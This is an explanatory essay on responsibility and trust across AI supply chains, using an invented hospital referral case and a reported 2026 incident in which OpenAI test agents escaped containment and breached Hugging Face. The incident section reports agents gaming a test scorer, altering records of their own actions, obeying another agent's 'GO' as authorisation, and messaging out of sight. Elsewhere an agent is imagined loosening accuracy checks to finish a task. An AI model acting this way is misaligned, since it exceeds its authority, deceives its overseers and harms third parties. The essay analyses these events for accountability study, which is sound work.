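# Justified trust in AI and the placing of responsibility in complex AI ecosystems

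## Background: AI ecosystems, responsibility and trust

An AI ecosystem is the set of people, organisations, technical systems and rules that together produce, run and oversee an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It usually centres on a developer, which trains the underlying AI model. An integrator builds a product on a model that someone else made, and a deployer uses the product in its own work. The ecosystem also includes data suppliers, cloud companies, regulators, the system's users and the people it affects. Responsibility concerns who must answer for what the system does, and trust concerns whether those who depend on the system, often without meeting its makers, have good grounds for relying on it.

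### Why an ecosystem and not a product

Until about two decades ago, a single organisation, often a single researcher, would build an entire machine-learning system. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) traces how that changed. Researchers began sharing datasets and outsourcing data labelling, then adapting existing models instead of training new ones. After 2022, businesses began building their own products on general-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. One of the paper's examples is an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation supplies the language model, the app's maker fine-tunes it (trains it further on specialised data), and two unrelated hospitals provide that data. At least four organisations have therefore shaped the app, not counting any that supplied computing power or older datasets.

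For the newest map of such connections, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 public documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026. They found about 9,700 organisations linked by supply, investment, ownership, partnership and regulation. They call the result a network rather than a chain because an organisation can be upstream of another (supplying it) in one relationship and downstream in the next, and because some things flow back upstream, such as user data used to improve models. The map is densest around the 36 large model providers from which the search started, and thinner around organisations that use the products, such as hospitals and schools.

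An AI ecosystem includes more than organisations. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) describes AI as part of a socio-technical system in which people, laws, institutions and social norms matter as much as the software. *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (Purves, Sturm and Madock, 2024) likewise treats AI as a distributed, complex system embedded in a larger institution. These systems are nested. For example, a model can be part of a product, which is part of a hospital's working routine, which is part of a health service with its own budget and targets. The same model can also be part of many unrelated products.

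Safety law has traditionally assumed that a product has one producer and a date on which it goes on sale, an assumption that fits AI badly. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a consultation paper that preceded the EU's AI Act, noted that European product-safety law focused mainly on the risks present when a product reached the market, whereas software updates and machine learning can introduce new risks afterwards. It also found the rules unclear when someone other than the producer adds AI to a product already on sale.

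The word "ecosystem" came into this field from business strategy. In *Predators and Prey*, the consultant James Moore (1993) urged managers to see a company as part of a business ecosystem rather than as a member of one industry. In such an ecosystem, companies from several industries cooperate and compete around an innovation and keep changing in response to one another. One of his main examples was the personal computer. Tandy, an early maker, tried to own the software for its machines and sold them only through its own shops, while Apple encouraged outside programmers, magazines and dealers. Tandy's sales were twice Apple's in 1979 ($95 million against $47.9 million) but lower than Apple's by 1982 ($466.4 million against $583.1 million). Moore wanted to know how a company comes to lead such a community and stay profitable in it, which is a different question from who is responsible when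 the joint work goes wrong.

In policy, the word "ecosystem" changed from a description to an aim. The European Commission proposed to build an "ecosystem of excellence" through research funding and skills, and an "ecosystem of trust", meaning a set of legal rules. The rules would give citizens the confidence to take up AI and companies the legal certainty to innovate.

The ecosystem metaphor has drawbacks. Unlike a rainforest, an AI ecosystem is held together by people's decisions: a board approved a release, a lawyer drafted the terms of service, a manager set a clinic's timetable. Talk of adaptation and survival can make those decisions look like natural events. It can also obscure who holds power. Cen and colleagues point out that companies controlling scarce resources near the top of the supply chain can set prices and indirectly control the risks further down. An AI ecosystem also has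 no natural boundary, so someone has to choose where to draw it, and a boundary drawn tightly around a hospital and its supplier leaves out the developer.

The most serious drawback of the ecosystem metaphor is that it can obscure who is responsible. An ecosystem has no awareness, makes no decisions and cannot respond to blame, so saying "the ecosystem failed" identifies nobody who could explain or repair the failure. Some theorists respond by looking for a higher-level duty, called meta-responsibility, to make sure that the separate responsibilities fit together and cover what they should. The metaphor's more modest benefit is that it keeps an inquiry from stopping at the nearest machine or person.

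### The referral case

An invented example, the referral case, illustrates these relations. A developer trains a general language model. An integrator uses it to build a referral assistant, which reads family doctors' referral letters and suggests how urgently each patient needs a hospital appointment. A hospital buys the assistant and chooses which clinics it covers and how many suggestions appear on the screen at once. A clinician at the hospital approves the suggestions in batches. A scheduling agent, an AI system from another company that carries out tasks by itself, then books an appointment for each approved suggestion.

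The arrangement works for months. Then the developer updates the model, and the assistant starts responding differently to certain descriptions of symptoms. It suggests a routine appointment for a patient whose letter describes urgent symptoms. The clinician approves the batch, the scheduling agent books the next routine slot, and the patient sees a specialist six weeks later than the symptoms required.

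The referral case involves an ordinary kind of failure. Hopkins and colleagues observe that an update to an upstream model can break the components built on it or make them behave unexpectedly, and that an organisation downstream may be unable to reverse the effect itself. The last step, scheduling, does not look dangerous on its own either. When the European Commission sorted uses of AI by risk in 2020, it gave hospital appointment scheduling as its example of a healthcare use in which a flaw would normally not justify legislation. The scheduling agent in the referral case has no flaw and books exactly what it receives. The harm comes from a wrong judgement of urgency introduced two steps earlier.

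### Four senses of "responsible"

"Who is responsible for the delay?" combines several questions. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates them by analysing the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor may be an AI system, an individual or an institution. The occurrence may be an output of the AI system (or its failure to produce one), a decision, action or omission by a person or institution, or a consequence of any of these. The developer's decision to release the update, the clinician's failure to open the letter and the late appointment are different occurrences, and a party can be responsible for one but not the others. The paper also distinguishes four senses of "responsible", which it adapts from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

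Causal responsibility is the most general kind. An actor is causally responsible for an event if the actor is one of its causes, though not necessarily the only or most important one. They suggest a test from legal theory: a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. In the case of the delay, the conditions are the updated model, an assistant that passes on the model's judgement unchanged, a screen that encourages bulk approval, a clinician who approves and an agent that books. Together they suffice for the delay, but they would not if any one were missing. The developer, integrator, hospital, clinician and scheduling company all pass the test, and so does the software. Because the test identifies so many causes, it helps safety engineers find every place where they could have interrupted the sequence, but it is useless by itself for deciding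 whom to blame.

Role responsibility consists of the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues propose four criteria for judging whether a role is reasonable. The role should be clearly described, suit the context, be achievable with the person's abilities and the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. The clinician's role as final check on the assistant looks doubtful on the third criterion. If the clinician has ten minutes to check forty suggestions, the hospital has assigned a duty that nobody could carry out properly.

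In this scheme, legal responsibility is liability, which means that the law can punish the actor or make the actor pay for a harm. In the common-law systems that Porter and colleagues describe, criminal liability generally requires both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. A civil claim in negligence requires that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Some liability requires no personal fault. The producer of a defective product can be strictly liable for damage, and an employer can be vicariously liable for the wrongs of an employee. The hospital might therefore have to compensate the patient for the clinician's negligence even if the hospital itself was not at fault.

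Moral responsibility has two layers. An event is morally attributable to an actor when it is fair to ask that actor for reasons. Beyond causing the event, the actor must satisfy two conditions that philosophers have discussed since Aristotle:

- **Control:** the actor could practically have chosen not to bring the event about, for example because nobody was forcing the choice.
- **Knowledge:** the actor was not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences.

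Moral accountability, as Porter and colleagues use the phrase, goes further because it means that the actor deserves resentment, blame or a demand for an apology. To deserve these, the actor must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that people owe one another.

An imagined collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one shows how the conditions apply to different people. A remote operator on shore sees the danger, but the connection fails before any command can reach the ship. The ship switches to autonomous operation, but its cameras are caked in salt and its collision-avoidance system fails to classify the other vessel in time. Porter and colleagues conclude that the missing command is not attributable to the operator, who had no control at that moment, although a failure to raise the alarm by other means might be. The ship's owner could have kept the cameras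 clean and could have foreseen the possible consequences of neglecting them, and so plausibly meets both conditions.

In the referral case, control and knowledge were split among the parties. The developer controlled the update but may never have heard of the hospital. The integrator knew what the assistant was for and could have tested it again if it knew the model had changed. The clinician had the last chance to step in and the medical knowledge to spot the error, but didn't know about the update and perhaps had only seconds for each suggestion. Because control and knowledge come in degrees, several parties are probably each partly responsible. In practice, however, responsibility often falls on the person nearest the harm, who is the easiest to see and to sue. Porter and colleagues warn that clinicians in this position can become "liability sinks", held liable for faults that arose far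 upstream.

In Porter and colleagues' scheme, an AI system can have tasks and cause harm, but it is the only cause that cannot bear moral or legal responsibility, because it cannot choose not to act as it does. They offer this as an assumption, in line with current law and the dominant view among philosophers. The assumption matters because it requires an inquiry to look beyond the system to the people and institutions behind it.

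The four senses also depend on one another. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary for both liability and moral responsibility, but not sufficient for either. (Vicarious liability is an awkward fit, since the employer pays for what the employee caused.) An investigator can therefore name the clinician as a cause of the delay without accusing the clinician of anything.

### Answering to someone

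The sentence "A is responsible for O" does not specify to whom A is responsible, and Porter and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves this implicit. The terms "answerable" and "accountable" make it explicit. Someone is answerable for an event if others can properly ask them to explain and justify it. Someone is accountable if they must answer to a particular person or body that can impose consequences.

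*Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) adopts a definition of accountability by the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, under which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *LAAF* (2026), a proposal for assigning accountability in applications built on language models, divides this relation into actor, forum, standards, process and implications, and holds that it exists only when all five are present. Authors use the terms differently. *LAAF* calls the whole relation "answerability", while Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" to mean deserving blame, whether or not any forum exists to deliver it.

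In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) applies a similar test to AI itself, asking whether those affected can request information from it about its actions, discuss that information with it, and sanction it. Kun finds that today's AI too often fails this test. If so, any accountability the patient in the referral case gets has to come from people and organisations.

A full responsibility relation consists of who is responsible, for what, to whom, by which norm and with what consequence. The referral case contains several of these. The entries below are typical and do not describe any particular country's law.

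| Who | For what | To whom | By which norm | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Approving the batch | Professional regulator | Standards of good clinical practice | Warning, or loss of licence |
| Hospital | The care that the patient received | Patient, through a court | Duty of care | Compensation |
| Integrator | The assistant's performance | Hospital | Contract of sale | Damages, or loss of the contract |
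| Developer | Giving notice of the update | Integrator | Terms of service | Often little, if the terms limit it |

Contracts rarely create duties to outsiders, so a patient who wants to know what an update to an AI system changed has to ask the hospital, which has to ask the integrator, which has to ask the developer. The inquiry can stop at any of them. Negligence or product-liability law may offer a more direct route to compensation, but compensation would not itself explain what changed. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) discusses a parallel situation in government, where citizens can demand answers from the official who used a program but not from the company that designed it and set its priorities. It concludes that answerability in that situation is formal and not substantial.

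### Before the event and after it

Responsibility placement means deciding in advance, mostly through roles, contracts and regulations, who will answer for which part of a system's behavior. Responsibility attribution takes place after an event and uses evidence about causes, control, knowledge and breaches of duty to determine who was responsible for it.

The party responsible for preventing a harm can differ from the party responsible for compensating the victim, and sometimes should. The European Commission wanted each obligation to fall on whoever is best placed to address the risk, so developers would be responsible for risks that arise in development and deployers for many of those that arise in use. It expressly left open who should compensate a victim. The party best able to prevent a harm may lack the money to compensate the victim, while another party that had no means of preventing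 it may have money and insurance.

Bad placement of responsibility also makes later attribution harder to get right. Suppose that no contract or policy in the referral case gave anyone the job of testing the assistant after a change to the model. Investigators could then reconstruct the delay in detail and still find no specific duty that anyone had breached. Porter and colleagues anticipate this and fall back on the general standard of care and respect that every actor owes to others. That standard may support moral criticism of the integrator or the hospital, but it is a vaguer basis for argument than a named duty. Placement can also be clear but unfair. A hospital policy might declare the clinician responsible for every approved referral. This would make attribution quick, but it would be wrong to accept the result without asking whether the clinician had the time and information to do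 what the policy required.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Everyone in the referral case depended on someone or something else, but reliance and trust are different kinds of dependence. Relying on a person or thing means acting on the expectation that it will perform, with no moral expectation. The hospital relies on the scheduling agent much as it relies on its lifts. Trust, on most philosophical accounts, is reliance plus the expectation that the trusted party will honour a commitment or care about one's interests. The patient trusts the hospital in this sense. A faulty lift is an annoyance, but a patient who learns that nobody at the hospital read the letter may feel betrayed.

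Duenser and Douglas distinguish trust, an attitude that a person grants or withholds, from trustworthiness, a property of whatever the person trusts. Neither guarantees the other. People may overestimate a system and use it where it is unsafe, or underestimate it and leave a good tool unused. Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 research papers on responsible AI and found that authors repeatedly used the two terms interchangeably.

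They also describe a "duality of trust" in technology, in which people rely on the device and trust its supplier. A doctor may judge a diagnostic tool trustworthy while the patient does not, and the patient's outcome depends on the doctor, the tool and the company behind it. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust an AI system itself, or can only rely on it while trusting the people responsible for it.

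Trust is well placed when its object is trustworthy, whatever the reasons for trusting. It is justified when the person who trusts has good reasons for it. Before the model update, the hospital has months of good results, and its trust in the assistant is both justified and well placed. The morning after the update, the hospital has the same results and has heard of no change, so its trust is still justified, but it is no longer well placed because the assistant no longer deserves it. A patient who trusts the assistant in its good months merely because the hospital's name is familiar has trust that is well placed but poorly justified. Duenser and Douglas use the terms calibrated or warranted trust for a match between the user's attitude and the system's actual qualities, which is closer to well-placed trust than to justified trust.

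The distinction also matters for policy. The European Commission named lack of trust as a main factor holding back the use of AI. A government could use advertising to increase trust, and perhaps use, without giving anyone a better reason to trust AI.

Good results are one kind of reason to trust an AI system, and they may be the only kind that matters. But suppose the patient had asked before the appointment who would answer for a mistake by the assistant, and nobody at the hospital could say. The assistant's error rate would be the same whether or not anyone could say. Does the difficulty of saying who answers for a system still affect whether trust in it is justified?

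## Why responsibility becomes harder to assign as an ecosystem grows

The hospital may be unable to say who answers for the referral assistant even if nobody has been secretive or negligent. Too many people may have shaped the assistant, nobody may be able to explain what the model learned, or a contract may have moved the consequences onto someone who could not have prevented the error. Some of these obstacles reduce each party's control over the outcome, and some reduce what each party knows. Others affect neither but make it harder for an investigator to trace what happened. A larger ecosystem usually has more of all these obstacles.

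### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the best-known of these obstacles, the problem of many hands, in 1980. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, he pointed out that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, and in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or the group as a whole, and he argued that both distort the idea of responsibility.

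Control weakens when it is divided among many people. In the referral case, a programmer at the developer, a product manager at the integrator and a purchasing officer at the hospital each controlled only one step of the process. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) examines an excuse that is common in these conditions, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." In organisations this is often true, because one official can easily replace another. The clinician could truthfully say that any colleague on the same shift would have approved the batch. But every colleague could say the same, so if the excuse clears one of them, it clears them all. On Thompson's account, the clinician's approval therefore still counts as a cause, whatever the colleagues would have done.

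Thompson is equally strict about ignorance as an excuse. Executives can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. The developer's managers could not have known that their update would affect one patient's letter, but anyone who changes a model that other companies build on should expect some of those companies' products to behave differently. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they did not choose the options in front of them. The clinician did not choose to have only an hour for forty letters, but might have been able to refuse the task or report that nobody could do it properly.

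He also advises describing the outcome narrowly. Investigators will not identify anyone in particular who caused "unsafe AI in hospitals", but they have a better chance of identifying who failed to retest the assistant after the update.

All this makes the problem more tractable than its name suggests, but Thompson concedes that even after an inquiry has blamed everyone who deserves it, the harm can exceed the sum of the individual faults. Other philosophers call something close to this remainder a responsibility gap. Thompson responds by asking who had the authority and knowledge to change a defective process and failed to change it. Inside the hospital, that is whoever set the clinic's timetable, but there may be no such person for the referral case as a whole. Thompson had in mind organisations with a chain of command, and official bodies that can investigate them. The developer, the integrator,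 the hospital and the scheduling company have no common superior who could redesign how their work fits together.

### Bugs, scapegoats and disclaimers

In the mid-1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computing raises three barriers to accountability besides many hands. Ethics Unwrapped, a collection of teaching materials from the University of Texas, uses all four barriers to discuss the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s.

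One barrier to assigning responsibility is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable. If every program contains errors, any particular error can seem to be nobody's fault. The developer in the referral case might say that no update to a language model is free of mistakes. That is true, but it is also a good reason to test each update on realistic referral letters and to warn customers before releasing it. Although the developer did not know about the individual error, everyone knew about the general risk.

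People also blame the computer. The clinician may naturally tell the patient, "The system said routine." This is accurate about causes, but it makes responsibility harder to trace because the inquiry ends at the machine. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, find the same effect in the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that works without a prompt at each step, whereas philosophers who follow Kant use it for a being that can give itself moral law. Anyone who explains a failure as "autonomous behaviour" borrows some of the philosophers' meaning and seems to explain the event without identifying a responsible person. Medsker and Virmani point out that when an AI system deletes a company's live database, people defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use.

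The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim the rights of an owner while disclaiming the duties. Even if the developer has complete control over its model, knows its weaknesses and admits that the update caused the error, it may still owe the patient nothing.

Contracts can extend this arrangement along the whole chain. The developer's terms of service limit what it owes the integrator. The integrator's licence requires the hospital to have a clinician check every suggestion, and the hospital's policy makes the clinician responsible for the check. Each document moves the risk towards someone with less control over the model. Confidentiality clauses can also make an error harder to trace if they prevent the integrator from telling the hospital which model it was using that day. A company might justify passing the risk along on the grounds that the party closest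 to the patient knows most about the patient and can buy insurance. That is sometimes a sound reason, but not when the contract depends on a check that nobody has time to perform.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

Porter and colleagues describe machine-learning systems as under-specified because they reach goals without explicit instructions for doing so. If the referral assistant were conventional software, an engineer could search it for the rule that turned an urgent case into a routine one. A language model contains no such rule. The update changed a vast number of numerical settings, which together produced the new response to certain symptoms. The developer cannot simply read from these settings how the model will treat an unfamiliar letter, so its behaviour is harder to know in advance. Its decisions are also harder to trace afterwards, and nobody can give the patient a reason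 for the one it made.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts can often assign liability without explaining how an AI system reached its output. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone. The patient's delay would support a similar inference, since a competent service does not treat urgent symptoms as routine. But the car case has an obvious defendant, whereas the referral passed through four organisations, and a failure at any of them could have caused the delay. Lior thinks the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with companies that host or deploy a model bearing a share when their choices contribute to the harm. Someone would still have to establish what those companies chose and how much of the responsibility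 is theirs.

### Parts that nobody tests together

Engineers manage complexity by dividing software into modules, so that one team can use another's work without understanding its insides. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers about how this affects their sense of responsibility. The engineers often saw the questions in responsible-AI guidelines as beyond their power or outside their job, and tended to assign such work to the person before or after them in the chain. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a given party cannot see. A company usually knows its own suppliers and customers but may know nothing about theirs.

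In the referral case, the developer tests the new model's general abilities. The integrator tested the assistant thoroughly, but on the old model. The hospital checks that staff can use the screen, and the scheduling company checks that each booking matches an approval. All of these tests can pass without anyone checking whether a patient with urgent symptoms gets an urgent appointment. Modular work mainly weakens what each party knows, but that does not necessarily excuse their ignorance. The integrator could have asked the developer for notice of updates, and the hospital could have asked the integrator what would happen after an update.

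Many products build on models from the few dozen large providers in Cen and colleagues' map, so the modules also come from fewer sources than the number of finished products suggests. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, describes a typical agent as a language model combined with an approved tool, a standard interface to other software, or direct control of a computer. A company that deploys an agent may therefore control neither the model nor the services on which the agent acts.

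DeBardeleben describes how, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic briefly suspended both for everyone because it could not verify nationality in real time. Any business that had built a product on one of the models lost access to that model through a decision it had no part in. A faulty update to a model can also affect every product built on it. If fifty hospitals use assistants built on one model, each may see a few odd referrals and treat them as local mistakes, while only the developer can notice the pattern.

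Responsibility can be harder to trace in open-source software than in systems that depend on a few large providers, because an investigator may have no clear place to start. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) consider an agent built on code from contributors worldwide and argue that tracing liability to any single party may be practically impossible. They also imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died.

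### Systems that change, and agents that call other agents

The update in the referral case weakened the hospital's knowledge because it made months of good results out of date without anyone there noticing. Updates also make errors harder to trace. To find out whether the new model caused the error, an investigator would want to run the patient's letter through both versions. The investigator cannot make this comparison if the developer has retired the old version or the integrator kept no record of which version was running at the time. Changes in use can have the same effect. A hospital that raises the number of suggestions per screen from ten to forty has also altered the system, and may not record the change.

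When agents call other agents, they add steps that no person sees. Suppose the scheduling agent no longer books a slot itself but asks the hospital's bed-management agent for one, and that agent asks a transport company's agent whether the patient can get there. Each request includes an instruction but few of the reasons for it. By the last step, the record contains no symptoms, and an error that a human clerk might have questioned looks like an ordinary booking.

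Speed further reduces control, because agents can act faster than a supervisor can intervene. Medsker and Virmani list speed, distributed causation, and gaps in the law as the three causes of what they call an accountability vacuum. An agent can also damage the evidence while following its instructions exactly. DeBardeleben imagines an agent told to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could loosen the accuracy checks until the run finishes, which would complete the task but hide the fault that the scientists needed to find. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk their career, but an agent has no career to lose. DeBardeleben calls this difference accountability asymmetry, and it places more responsibility on the people who decide what the agent may do.

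### Blame that lands on the nearest person

These obstacles often cause blame to fall on the wrong person, the one nearest the harm. Madeleine Clare Elish called this the moral crumple zone in a 2019 paper of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technological system, even if the operator had little control over how it behaved. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Much of the attention fell on the pilots' mistakes, although years of automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

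The clinician whose name is on the approval in the referral case is in the same position. Porter and colleagues' term "liability sinks" describes the legal side of this problem, while Elish's term also covers reputation and moral blame.

Medsker and Virmani extend the concern to unacknowledged workers. Systems that companies advertise as autonomous often rely on data annotators, content moderators and junior operators on short contracts to correct their output. In their view, the myth of autonomy hides this labour and exposes the workers to liability.

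The nearest person can still be at fault, however. A clinician with ample time who approved forty referrals without opening one would deserve much of the blame. An inquiry can distinguish such a person from an innocent one by applying the conditions of control and knowledge, provided that it also applies them to people further away.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. Both companies published accounts of what happened. The incident involved far fewer organisations than most AI products do, but it still took time to establish who was involved.

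Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion from end to end, that it did not know which model was behind them, and that it had informed law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own tests, and on 20 July the two companies found that their evidence matched. OpenAI went public on 21 July. Forlini (2026) stresses in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. During that week, Hugging Face could not identify the source of the attack, and OpenAI did not know that its tests had affected another company.

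Even tracing what happened depended on other companies. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It finished the analysis with an openly available model on its own computers.

OpenAI later wrote that no human had directed the agents' dangerous actions. But humans made a series of choices without which the intrusion would probably not have happened. The table draws on OpenAI's statement of 21 July, its fuller account of 26 August (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026), and its technical report of the same day. The last column is an inference from the roles these documents describe.

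| Choice | What people knew or could have known | Who could answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the models to pursue advanced attacks, with their usual refusals reduced | The purpose of the test was to measure dangerous abilities | Researchers who designed the test and managers who approved it |
| Leaving off the safeguards that protect OpenAI's public products | OpenAI did this on purpose | The same people, and OpenAI's safety leadership |
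| Not running monitors of the models' written reasoning on these tests | OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs | Whoever decided where monitoring applied |
| Setting tasks that might be impossible and allowing very long attempts | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Researchers who designed the test |
| Letting a test continue after an alert on 27 June | Responders had linked unusual activity to the test | On-call staff, and whoever set the rules for stopping a test |
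| Resuming the tests on 7 July | Responders had found a serious compromise of an internal system two days earlier | Leaders of the incident response |
| Running Hugging Face's defences as they stood | Hugging Face knew that it processed files from strangers | Hugging Face's security leadership |

Some of these choices were reasonable on their face. A test with every safeguard switched on measures the safeguards as well as the model, so OpenAI had a justification for removing them from the model. But removing them made everything around the model, including the monitoring, more important. After the incident, OpenAI found that its public product's setup could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that the monitoring system it was using in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had studied the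 incident by then, so this estimate may overstate what a monitor would have caught in July.

The warnings are a small example of many hands inside one company. In late May an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the compromise of 5 July had the authority to act on this, but did not grasp that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Thompson's test for ignorance is whether the leaders should have expected trouble of that general kind, and by 5 July they had direct evidence that agents under test could break into an internal system. They repaired the damage and restarted the tests, and then a supplier's software turned out to have another flaw. Nobody had known about that flaw, but it was not hard to imagine a second one so soon after the first.

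The on-call staff who advised on 27 June that the test need not stop are the obvious candidates for a moral crumple zone, because they were closest to a decision that looks bad in hindsight. But OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a test. This suggests that the staff lacked clear rules in June. If so, much of the responsibility for their advice belongs to whoever should have written them.

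OpenAI's accounts mention "an internal team", "on-call response staff" and "leaders" without naming anyone. There is a case for this, because engineers report problems more readily when they do not expect public blame. Thompson criticised a similar choice by the 9/11 Commission, which declined to assign individual blame because it wanted to give a full account and draw lessons. He found this reasoning puzzling, because a full account would seem to include who was responsible for the key decisions. OpenAI could reasonably keep the names from the public, as long as a body with the power to act on them knows them.

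At OpenAI's request, two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July. According to Forlini, they counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and 700 of those agents took part in the attack. The late-May warning, the advice of 27 June and the response of 5 July all came before the period they studied. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs. When Forlini wrote in August, the company had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents.

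Many reports nevertheless mainly blamed the models, as Fatimah (2026) did in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. DeBardeleben objects that saying a model "went rogue" misplaces accountability. On his reading, the system simply kept pursuing its objective after the containment failed. A story about a disobedient model also suggests that a better-behaved model would be enough to fix the problem, and draws attention away from how the pursuit of a test score came to affect another company's systems.

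METR and Redwood's findings complicate the first part of this argument. The agents had found a way to produce answers to the test before the attack. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could disguise how they had obtained the answers, and some altered records of their own actions. They were therefore pursuing a passing mark, which is not the objective OpenAI intended. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that its instructions did not cover Hugging Face's systems, and paused. It resumed when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation although no person had given any. Other agents refused to take part.

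The models did misbehave, and calling the incident an ordinary accident would be misleading, but it does not follow that they are responsible. A model cannot give Hugging Face an explanation that commits it to anything, compensate anyone or change the conditions of the next test. People at OpenAI can do all of these things, and OpenAI accepts that it must train its agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. Saying that "the model went rogue" describes part of what happened, but it attributes the incident to the one participant that cannot answer for it.

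Hugging Face also bears some responsibility, mainly to its own customers. It says it has closed the weaknesses the agents used and improved its alerts, so that a serious alarm now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Its failings do not make OpenAI any less responsible.

Several bodies have begun to demand answers. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, as Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*. Senator Josh Hawley sent the company sixteen questions and called it reckless to have continued testing after detecting the behaviour, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. In December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and of Anthropic, whose model had attacked three organisations during tests.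 Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, notes a dispute over whether the AI Act's exemption for research covers such testing. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in August that the company would not take legal action "at this time", as eNCA reported in *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*

Ryan Calo, co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, doubts that a criminal case would succeed, because prosecutors would have to show at least recklessness. He expects it will become easier to prove that a developer could have anticipated such incidents, now that they have begun to happen.

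## Measuring each party's share of responsibility

The intrusion at Hugging Face followed from at least seven choices by different people. Under the measure that Chockler and Halpern (2004) proposed in *Responsibility and Blame*, it is often wrong to give each choice a seventh of the responsibility, or to shrink every share if an investigator finds an eighth choice.

### Degrees of responsibility

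Most definitions of a cause are all-or-nothing. Under the usual test, an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This works when a candidate wins an election 6–5, because any one of the six winning voters could have reversed the result. But when the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote made a difference, so under this test nobody's vote caused the victory.

Chockler and Halpern instead measure responsibility by how much else would have to change before an act became decisive. If k is the smallest number of other changes that would make it decisive, the act's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one voter's vote decided the result, so each voter has degree 1/6. In the 6–5 election, k is zero for each of the six winning voters, so each has degree 1. Those who voted for the loser have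 degree 0, because they did not cause the victory.

People seem to assign responsibility in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain events, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility within a group better than two alternatives: a simple test of whether the outcome would still have happened had the player acted differently, and a measure of how far each player's count was from the right answer.

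### Two versions of the referral case

Suppose that four safeguards were available after the faulty update in the referral case. The developer could have tested the new model on referral letters, the integrator could have retested the assistant, the clinician could have opened the letter, and the scheduling company could have compared each booking with its referral letter. All four failed, but any one of them would have prevented the patient's delay, so each failure was decisive and each party has degree 1.

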